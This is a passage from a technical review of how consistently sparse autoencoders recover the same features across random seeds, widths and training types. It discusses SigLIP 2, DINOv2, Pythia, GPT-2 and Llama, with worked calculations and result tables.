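Li's experiments cover only image encoders, including SigLIP's. They do not include SigLIP's text encoder or the language model of a system such as LLaVA. An ablation's effect on a generated answer could depend on much less image information than the encoder's full output contains.

The SAEs are also unusually dense. Those at layer 6 of DINOv2 have 552 active features per token, compared with 20 in the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP. The densest SAEs have the lowest share of passing pairs and the sparsest have the highest. But Li used one training recipe with the same λ throughout, so density varies along with the layer, encoder and width, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from density. A sweep of λ at a single layer and width would separate the effect of density from the effects of the other three.

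## How many features come back when only the seed changes?

Papadimitriou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on a vision-language model. They trained five BatchTopK SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different seed. The average stability between runs was 0.16 for all features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest energy in each run, which account for about 99% of all activation.

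They conclude that commonly active features are stable and that nearly all the instability comes from rarely active ones. The first claim is well supported. If a share $s$ of the 512 pairs had a cosine below 0.7 and all the others matched perfectly, the mean would be at most $1 - 0.3s$. A mean of 0.92 therefore requires at least 73% of the pairs to reach 0.7. The selection also lowers the mean slightly, because a feature that ranks 500th in one run and 530th in another can't be paired with its true counterpart.

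### What the other 3,584 features would have to score

The two stability values imply a third, for the features outside the top 512. If both values use the same matching and every decoder direction has length 1, the average $x$ for the remaining features follows from

$$512 \times 0.92 + 3{,}584 \times x = 4{,}096 \times 0.16$$

This gives an $x$ of about 0.05. That is also an upper limit on how well these features could match one another, because the Hungarian algorithm finds the highest total for the whole dictionary.

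A value of 0.05 is below chance, since the best matches between unrelated dictionaries of this width would average about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and about 0.09 in 1,536. It would be odd for features trained on the same data to match less closely than random directions do, so one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

The assumption about length is the most likely to fail. Papadimitriou and colleagues require each direction to have a length of at most 1, and their stability formula takes the dot product of the two vectors without dividing by their lengths. If the rare features had directions of length 0.6, a chance-level cosine of 0.13 would contribute 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.13, or about 0.05. At a length of 0.3, the same contribution would require a cosine of 0.57, far above chance. We therefore can't tell from the overall figure of 0.16 whether the rare features are unrelated across runs or partly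 similar but short. Dividing by the lengths before matching would distinguish the two cases.

### Does the result depend on centring?

Papadimitriou and colleagues normalised the embeddings but do not mention subtracting the mean, and their SAE has no decoder offset. Image and text embeddings lie in separate cones, so each embedding shares a large component with the others of its modality. Without an offset, some features must reconstruct that component. Those features would have high energy and would probably return in every run, even if the rest of the dictionary changed.

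The common component could also raise the cosines of the other high-energy features. If it supplied 30% of the squared length of both directions in a pair, a cosine of 0.92 would correspond to a cosine of (0.92 − 0.3) / 0.7, or 0.89, between the remaining parts. If it supplied 60%, that cosine would still be 0.80. The lack of centring is therefore unlikely to overturn the main result.

It matters more for the claim about 99% of activation. Some of that activation probably reconstructs the average image or caption, which does not help distinguish one image from another. The share of variance that the 512 features explain after centring would better measure how much they capture.

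### What is lost without the rare features

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many low-energy features are coherent, such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". High-energy features represent more common properties, such as "red" or "two women". They recommend treating the low-energy features with caution because they are unstable, but excluding them would remove seven-eighths of the dictionary.

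A feature's energy is how often it is active multiplied by how strongly. If a "red" feature is active on 5% of inputs with a strength of 0.2, and a "yak" feature on one input in 10,000 with a strength of 0.5, their energies are 0.01 and 0.00005. The "yak" feature is stronger when active, but it has 1/200 of the energy because COCO contains few yaks. In a collection of wildlife photographs, it could be one of the highest-energy features. Energy therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. A researcher looking for something unusual, such as a rare medical sign, will probably find it among the unstable features.

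An unstable "yak" feature means that the SAE uses one of its 4,096 features for yaks in only some of the five runs. The SigLIP 2 encoder is the same in every run, so the instability also does not mean that SigLIP 2 represents yaks unreliably.

### Changing the mix of images and text

Papadimitriou and colleagues also retrained their SAEs on seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, ranging from five images per text to five texts per image. Mixtures with a larger share of images produced more image features, and likewise for text. They report that the high-energy features remained much the same.

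This second finding is weaker than the seed result because it relies on comparing plots by eye. The plots use UMAP, which maps high-dimensional vectors onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. High-energy features appeared in similar regions of the map for SigLIP 2, SigLIP and CLIP, but the study gives no stability value for any pair of mixtures. Two directions in the same region may still differ considerably. The natural test would be to match the top 512 features across mixtures and compare their stability with the 0.92 between seeds.

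The mixtures are also fairly mild. Even at five to one, the less common modality supplies a sixth of the data. If the total stayed at 600,000 embeddings, that modality would have 100,000, and a feature active on 5% of them would have 5,000 examples. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude from the result that the high-energy features do not simply reflect the data. But COCO is the only source of embeddings they describe, so the experiment tests the balance between images and captions, not the choice of dataset.

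### Language models: between 30% and 53% shared

Paulo and Belrose ran the best-known seed study on language-only models. Using their 0.7 threshold, they found that SAEs trained with two different seeds shared 30% of their features when each had 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth feedforward layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

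The Pythia figure is somewhat uncertain. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group to which both belong, gives 53% for what seems to be the same experiment, with the same model, width, amount of data and threshold. Neither account explains the difference, so a gap of ten points between two studies of this kind may mean little.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would remain unique however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

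The same features also tend to return in each run. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, rather than 35%. The pattern is similar in Li's effect test on SigLIP's image encoder, where 41% of matched pairs pass. If passes were independent, about 3% of features would pass in all four other runs, but 33% do (211 of the 640 sampled). A feature that appears in two runs is therefore a good candidate to appear in a third, so even one extra training run can help separate stable features from the rest.

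### Which features return

Frequency explains part of the difference between stable and unstable features. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and grouped the matched pairs by how often they are active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
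| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The means rise steadily with frequency, as the SigLIP 2 result suggested they would. But the spread within most groups is wide, so frequency is a poor predictor of whether any single feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern on the same model. Their most frequent features recurred in all eight other runs and their least frequent in none, but many unshared features were active more often than the average shared one.

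Even the rarest group in the table has a mean cosine of 0.51, far above chance, so rarity alone need not make features unrecognisable across runs. The amount of data may matter more. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million had 500 examples. In a set of 600,000 embeddings, a feature active on one in 100,000 has only six. Training on more captioned images might make a "yak" feature in SigLIP 2 considerably more stable, and this would be easy to test.

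Song and colleagues also used synthetic data to study the effect of frequency. They divided the true features into groups, made some groups more common than others, and gave the SAE only 80 features for 800 true ones. The number of SAE features for each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many. The SAE also recovered common groups more accurately.

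### Are the unshared features interpretable?

Paulo and Belrose had a language model label the features of two Pythia SAEs, then tested each label on 100 text samples that activate the feature and 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would give about 0.5. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also had high scores.

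One feature in the first SAE, for instance, activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to show the contrast, so it is not typical. Still, a researcher who trained only the second SAE would have missed a readable feature.

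A good label does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned, either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, a language model, with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels could still score highly on the random copy. However, the share of stable features was large for the trained model and collapsed for the random one over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Stability and labelling scores therefore measure different things, and the drop in stability revealed a failure that the labelling scores did not.

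The labels of a matched pair tend to agree when the cosine is high. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of paired labels from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, and 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the gap is large.

### Is TopK or L1 more stable?

Studies disagree on which type of SAE gives more consistent features. Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with 2,000 features, about 10% of them active on each input, on the vision-only encoder DINOv2. Stability over four runs was 0.71 for the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 0.54 for both TopK and JumpReLU. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 on GPT-2, even after controlling for sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK gave the most consistent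 features of seven types, with a score of about 0.80 for TopK.

| | Fel and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DINOv2 (vision-only) | GPT-2 (language-only) | Pythia-160M (language-only) |
| Measure | Mean matched cosine | Share of features with both cosines at least 0.7 | Mean absolute matched cosine |
| Choice of settings | Same sparsity for all types | Sparsity controlled | Settings with the highest agreement for each type |
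| More stable type | L1 | L1 and Gated | TopK and BatchTopK |

Song and colleagues present their result as a reply to the pessimism about SAEs, and they attribute the 30% figure for Llama to standard SAEs. Paulo and Belrose do not call that SAE standard, and EleutherAI's post says its experiments cover only TopK, so the figure is not good evidence that TopK solves the problem of seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose still claim in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that TopK depends more on the seed.

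Part of the conflict probably comes from how each group chose its settings. Song and colleagues ran a sweep for each type and kept the configuration with the highest agreement over three runs. TopK can reach 0.80 with this careful tuning, while the other two studies compare the types at a given sparsity. It is therefore not reasonable to expect 0.80 from a downloaded SAE that was tuned for reconstruction.

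Rare features may explain more of it. On Pythia, the standard SAE had many features in the lowest frequency groups, and these pulled its average down. On DINOv2, none of the three types had any dead features. L1 may therefore be less stable when many of its features are rarely used. Comparing the types only on features above a given frequency would test this and show whether the ranking matters for the features people read.

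Song and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect TopK to do well. A theorem from dictionary learning says that two dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scaling, if both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k features per input and no two such codes give the same vector. The data must also include enough combinations of features. For a dictionary of $n$ features, the theorem guarantees this with a suitable set of

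$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16 features and a k of 3, as in their synthetic experiment, this is 3 × 560², or 940,800, although the experiment succeeded with 50,000. With 16,384 features, it is over 10²⁴ even for a k of 3. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs exactly. The theorem explains why consistent dictionaries are possible, but it doesn't predict that TopK will be more consistent than L1 in practice.

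EleutherAI's post suggests that the older L1 SAEs may agree more across seeds because they are trained less aggressively for sparsity. The DINOv2 comparison counts against this as a full explanation, since L1 was more stable there at the same sparsity. But L1 also reconstructed less well, and the two older methods that reconstructed worst, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, were even more stable, at 0.93 each. Methods that reconstruct less well may concentrate on the common patterns that every run finds.

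A common offset in the directions cannot explain L1's lead in stability on DINOv2. Fel and colleagues report each dictionary's stable rank, which is low when many directions share a large component. For directions of length 1, the average cosine between them is at most 1 divided by the stable rank. That limit is 1/87, or about 0.01, for L1 and lower for TopK and JumpReLU, which is too small to account for the 0.17 gap in stability.

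None of these studies settles which type to use on a vision-language model. The two that compare types at a controlled sparsity both favour L1, but neither reports a figure for embeddings that include text. The SigLIP 2 experiment used only BatchTopK, so it can't show whether its 0.16 would have been higher with an L1 penalty.

### Wider dictionaries have a lower share but more stable features

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion of features shared across seeds falls as the dictionary grows. The even lower proportion on Llama 3 8B fits this trend, but Llama is also a far larger model, so dictionary size is not the only difference.

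Li gives a cleaner comparison on an image encoder, with two sets of SAEs on layer 11 of DINOv2. The sets differ only in width, with five seeds each and the same λ. Li counts a match as strong if both its cosines exceed 0.7.

| Width | Strong matches among 2,560 pairs | Share | Implied number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2,016 | 79% | about 2,400 |
| 6,144 | 1,301 | 51% | about 3,100 |

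The last column is the share multiplied by the width. Doubling the width sharply lowers the share of strong matches, but the wider dictionary still has about 700 more features with a strong match in another run. A wide SAE can therefore find more reproducible features and still have a lower percentage, because it also finds many that are not reproducible.

At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports results from five seeds of an SAE with only 15 features, trained on layer 16 of the language model ORZ-7B. On average, 93% of features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.89, but one pair of runs shared only 12 of the 15 features. An SAE this small can record only very broad patterns, so this stability requires giving up most of the detail that a feature table usually provides.

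When Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones very closely, scoring 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run used the extra features differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the match fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean either that a good dictionary has surplus features or that a poor one has too few.

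Width also doesn't explain the differences between studies. The SigLIP 2 SAEs have a quarter as many features as Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, but their overall stability is lower, at 0.16 compared with about 0.80. The studies also differ in the model, the amount of data, the choice of settings and the measure.

### Sparsity, training time and depth

Paulo and Belrose found that raising k in a TopK SAE on Pythia reduces the overlap between seeds. Song and colleagues report that agreement is lower when k is either too high or too low. If k is too high, an SAE has many equally good ways to combine features, and if it is too low, the SAE cannot represent concepts consistently. Both findings can hold if Paulo and Belrose's values of k are all above the best one. Song and colleagues propose choosing k by its agreement score, because reconstruction always improves as k grows and so can't be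 used to choose k. This would require several runs at each k, and it would miss cases where every run merges the same properties.

The evidence on sparsity is indirect for image encoders. Fel and colleagues' sweep includes SigLIP's encoder, but they plot stability against reconstruction error rather than L0. Papadimitriou and colleagues report seed results for only one configuration. A sweep of k with several seeds on SigLIP 2 would show whether the 0.16 is typical or reflects a poor setting.

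Longer training increases agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia, and in Song and colleagues' experiments the BatchTopK score was still rising after 250,000 steps. Some published instability may therefore come from stopping training early, although Paulo and Belrose measured their 42% after training on 8 billion tokens.

The effect of depth depends on the model. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across Pythia's middle layers, with less in the early layers and the last one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that features generally become more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, with exceptions in some Pythia settings. Overlap also depends on the site within a layer. Features from the feedforward layers overlapped more than those from the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. A stability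 value for one layer is therefore a poor estimate for another.

### Equal scores can hide different features

Two SAEs can get nearly the same scores on the usual quality measures, such as reconstruction error, and still learn different features. Li's five runs on SigLIP's image encoder each left 9.6% of the variance unexplained and had between 221 and 225 active features per token, but only 52% of the sampled pairs were strong matches. On layer 6 of DINOv2, every run left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, but only 20% of pairs were strong matches.

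The same problem arises when researchers score an SAE by its effect on the model's predictions. On GPT2-small, a language-only model, Braun and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs, "end-to-end" SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, and SAEs trained to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers.

They retrained each type from a second seed and, for every decoder direction, found the nearest neighbour in the other run. The ordinary SAEs and the third type learned similar features from both seeds, but the end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. The end-to-end SAE still matched the ordinary one on prediction loss, so that score alone doesn't show that only the ordinary SAE gives a repeatable list of features.

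Their scores were equal only for the predictions, and the end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately, both at its own layer and at later ones. Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions through different paths in the later layers. Requiring the later activations to match as well removes most of that freedom, which would explain why the third type was stable.

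### The missing evidence on multimodal language models

No published study appears to have compared seeds for SAEs trained on the language model in a system such as LLaVA, at least among preprints since mid-2025. The SigLIP 2 result concerns embeddings of whole images and captions. Li and Fel and colleagues studied image encoders, and the remaining studies used text-only language models or synthetic data.

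The text-only figures are a poor substitute because, as Kravets and colleagues found, image tokens can behave very differently from words inside the same language model. Image features could be more stable across seeds than text features because each picture supplies hundreds of tokens, or less stable because many of those tokens are nearly identical. Retraining one of Rajaram and colleagues' LLaVA-Next SAEs from a few new seeds would give a first answer if the comparison reported features active on image tokens separately from those active on text.

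## Why do separate runs find different features?

An SAE's loss has many solutions that are equally good or nearly so, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. They had no explanation for why different optima share so few features. A small geometric example shows that two solutions can be equally good and share no directions.

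### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose the activation vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Hue could produce such a circle, because colours run from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. An SAE with four directions spaced 90° apart can reconstruct every point exactly. A point at an angle θ between 0° and 90° is cos θ times the first direction plus sin θ times the second. Averaged over the circle, the SAE's feature activations sum to 4/π, about 1.27.

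Rotating all four directions by 45° leaves the loss unchanged because the circle looks the same after any rotation. The labels below are invented, and the penalty leaves out shrinkage, which would affect both runs equally.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Labels | red, lime, cyan, violet | orange, green, blue, pink |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
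| Sparsity penalty | 1.27λ | 1.27λ |

Each direction in the second run lies halfway between two directions in the first, so its highest decoder cosine with any first-run direction is cos 45°, or 0.71. Both runs found the same plane, but the data give no reason to treat "red" as a basic unit and "orange" as a mixture, or the reverse.

The two features have a cosine of 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, but they are far from interchangeable. Each is active on half the circle, but the halves only partly overlap, and their activation cosine is 0.76. The layer error that Li uses would be 0.93, almost as high as for a match that contributes nothing.

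The cosine between matching features falls lower when the SAE divides the shape more coarsely. If each run places 36 evenly spaced directions around a circle, every direction is within 5° of one in the other run, so a test that compares directions would miss that their placement is arbitrary. With only six directions along the axes of a sphere, a rotated direction's highest cosine with any of them can be as low as 0.58.

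Shapes like this do occur in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle. Moving an activation along such a shape changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape. They argue that SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the same shape in different but equally valid ways, and offer this as an explanation of earlier seed results.

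### When only one dictionary fits

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives four conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. The SAEs must reconstruct accurately, the data must cover the space densely, features must occur in varied enough combinations, and the features active on any two inputs, taken together, must have directions nearly at right angles. The circle doesn't meet the last condition, because four directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another.

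They also prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can use different features to reconstruct the same input. Suppose two TopK SAEs with k = 2 both contain all eight directions from the table. One could reconstruct a point at 20° from the directions at 0° and 45°, with activations of 0.60 and 0.48. The other could use 0° and 90°, with activations of 0.94 and 0.34. Both reconstructions are exact, so the TopK loss is the same. An L1 penalty would favor the first pair, whose activations add up to 1.08 rather than 1.28. This may be part of the reason L1 often gives more stable features, although it can't distinguish between the two sets of four directions.

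### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In the largest seed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2, a language-only model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a k of 64. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

A feature's chance of reappearing was estimated as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. With 95 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 5 percentage points. This method allows several features to match the same direction, but one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm gave nearly the same matches.

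On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Two of their tables cover this configuration and differ slightly, with 45% or 52% of features stable and 8% or 10% unstable. Many of the remaining features are close to the 95% threshold.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. At these rates, only two or three of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable, while more than 30 are stable.

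To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, the group deleted random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction, with four unstable features for every stable one. Given how often each kind activates on average, this removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still made the reconstruction only slightly worse, while deleting the stable ones made it much worse. The same was true of GPT-2's next-word predictions when the group inserted the edited reconstructions into the model. Stable features also have more of the very strong activations, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

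### What the unstable features respond to

A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature was active. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features. Among descriptions that predicted reasonably well, the wording differed sharply:

| Word in the description | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
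| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 told the two groups apart from the descriptions alone in 88 of 100 cases. But the contrast shrinks quickly above the cut-off. Among features that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs, "substring" and "phrase" were already equally common, at about 21% each.

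Images may not behave the same way. One of the unstable SigLIP 2 features that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe is "yaks", a concept rather than a surface pattern.

### The same region, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features at least occupy the same part of the activation space in every run. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another, where it did almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.18.

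They also measured how many dimensions each group of directions effectively uses. The unstable features used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while an equally large set of stable features used about 620. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run were close to those in other runs. This overlap is weaker evidence than the classifier, because dictionaries trained on the same activations would share their main dimensions to some extent anyway. A subspace of 450 dimensions is also much larger than the two-dimensional plane in the circle example.

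A synthetic test shows that the mechanism can work. In a 32-dimensional space, 80 features could point in any direction and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The subspaces that the SAEs learned for the plane features were still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

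The group partly recovered the 20 true feature directions by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to the contribution of an unstable feature and clustering the results. The method requires knowing how many true directions there are, so it isn't practical for a real model.

Rotation within the plane can't explain the 25% on its own, because each of four evenly spaced directions would always have a partner with similarity above 0.7. The learned features probably also have components outside the plane.

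### Other models, widths and SAE types

The group repeated the measurement on three language models. The table gives the narrowest and widest dictionaries, with 16,384 and 65,536 features.

| Model and layer | Unstable, narrow | Unstable, wide | Stable, narrow | Stable, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
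| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

A second comparison varied the SAE type on layer 7 of GPT-2, at a width of 16,384. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

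| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
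| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Raising k makes TopK features less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found on Pythia. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain why L1 and JumpReLU features are more stable. The denser L1 SAE explains almost as much variance as TopK at k = 32 but has about a ninth as many unstable features. JumpReLU matches TopK's best reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features.

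### Rarity, data, splitting and dead features

Rare features have little influence on the loss. If an SAE lacks a feature that occurs on a share $p$ of inputs with strength $a$, the squared error rises by about $pa^2$. By this measure, missing the "yak" feature from the energy example adds 80 times less error than missing the "red" one. If one input in 10,000 contains a yak, about two in three batches of 4,096 inputs contain none. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, also describes very rare features as hard to learn and very frequent ones as dominating the reconstruction loss.

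A shortage of examples could explain much of the instability in a small image dataset, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-2. There, an unstable feature of average frequency activated about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

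The evidence that feature splitting explains the differences between runs is mixed. If wider dictionaries split features arbitrarily, instability should rise with width. As width increased, the stable share fell in seven of the nine settings above, but the unstable share rose in only five. EleutherAI's post suggested a related explanation, absorption, in which different runs could absorb a general feature into different specific ones at a similar loss. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is not the main cause, because earlier work had found more of it at a lower k and after longer training, but they found more agreement between seeds in both cases. They also detected no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test was not designed for feedforward layers.

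Dead features lower any stability score that includes them, because nothing in the data corrects their directions. Instability also occurs without them, as Fel and colleagues' TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had no dead features and still scored only 0.54. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive features that had been inactive for more than 20 batches, but they did not test whether dead features cause instability. A large number of dead features might explain the outlying 46.8% for Pythia, and counting them would confirm or rule this out.

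### Is there a correct list to find?

All of these causes could prevent an SAE from finding a correct list of features, if one exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its units atomic, meaning that they could not be broken down further. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths on the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

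To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, researchers added features to it from a larger one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half as wide. One of these 657 responds to "make sure", and the smaller SAE's mean squared error was higher on inputs with that phrase (3.29) than on others (2.70).

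To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, as Zhao and colleagues later did in SAE++. An "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into directions including science, famous people, German and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Leask and colleagues attribute these combined features to the sparsity penalty, which favours them. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but an SAE with nine can give each combination its own feature, so that a blue square activates one feature instead of two.

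Leask and colleagues give strong evidence against completeness for the SAEs they tested. Their evidence against atomicity is weaker, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Neither test varied the seed, so the evidence against uniqueness comes from the seed studies. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Results on simulated data are more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), when the SAE's k matched the number of true features per input, an average of 92% to 99% of a small SAE's features kept a similar activation pattern in all the larger SAEs. This share fell when k was far too low. So widening an SAE need not replace its features if the data consist of separate features and k is set correctly. Researchers do not know whether either condition holds for a real model.

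### Noise or an arbitrary division?

A feature that fails to reappear in another run may be noise, in which case it gives no information about the model. Alternatively, the SAE may have divided a real structure at an arbitrary place. The plane or region the feature lies in is then informative, even though the feature's exact direction is not.

The classifier is the best evidence for arbitrary division, since noise would be unlikely to gather in the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from features that had reappeared often and trained it briefly. Some of the features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction and also supports arbitrary division. The small effect of deleting unstable features is consistent with either noise or arbitrary division. The group does not claim that every unstable feature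 comes from an arbitrary division.

Some features fit neither description. One may be Paulo and Belrose's readable Supreme Court citation feature, which the second SAE could have missed simply because it used its features for something else. An SAE could miss a rare visual concept such as "yaks" for the same reason.

### What is known about image models

Gerasimov et al. and Leask et al. used only language models and synthetic data. No published study appears to have tested whether unstable features occupy a reproducible region in an image encoder or a multimodal model.

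Nelson and colleagues compared seeds on DINOv2 patch tokens, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 features and a k of 40. The mean absolute cosine of matched features was 0.84, but on a typical patch only about 27 of the 40 active features in one run had an active match in the other. In the language model Pythia-160M, the cosine was 0.81 and about 23 of the 40 had an active match. Ambiguity about which features to activate therefore affects images as well as text, even when the dictionaries are similar. Fel and colleagues reported a much lower 0.54 for TopK on DINOv2. Their SAEs had about 200 active features, which fits the effect of k in GPT-2, although the training recipes also differed.

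Li's experiments on DINOv2 and SigLIP don't rule out a shared region, even though a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features rarely fixed a failed match. The circle example would fail that test too. The best weighted sum of the four turned features still has a layer error of 0.43, well above Li's limit of 0.25, because the features switch on and off at different points of the circle. A better test would train Gerasimov and colleagues' classifier on one of the five SigLIP 2 dictionaries and apply it to the other four. The classifier would have to treat image and text features separately, since the two modalities already lie in different parts of the space.

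## Can training be changed so that separate runs agree?

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained to try to make separate runs agree. The best-known example is the archetypal SAE, which builds its decoder directions from real activation vectors instead of leaving them unconstrained.

### How an archetypal SAE works

Fel and colleagues took the idea from archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. The method describes each data point as a mixture of "archetypes", each of which is a weighted average of data points.

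An SAE could not average over every activation vector, because DINOv2 produces more than 250 million of them from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means, a clustering method, to reduce the vectors to 32,000 centroids. These are the rows of a matrix $C$, which stays fixed during training. The decoder is

$$D = WC$$

Each row of $D$ is one decoder direction, and the matching row of $W$ holds one weight for each centroid. Training adjusts $W$ instead of $D$. At each step, the code sets negative weights to zero and divides every row by its sum, so the weights in each row are never negative and add up to 1.

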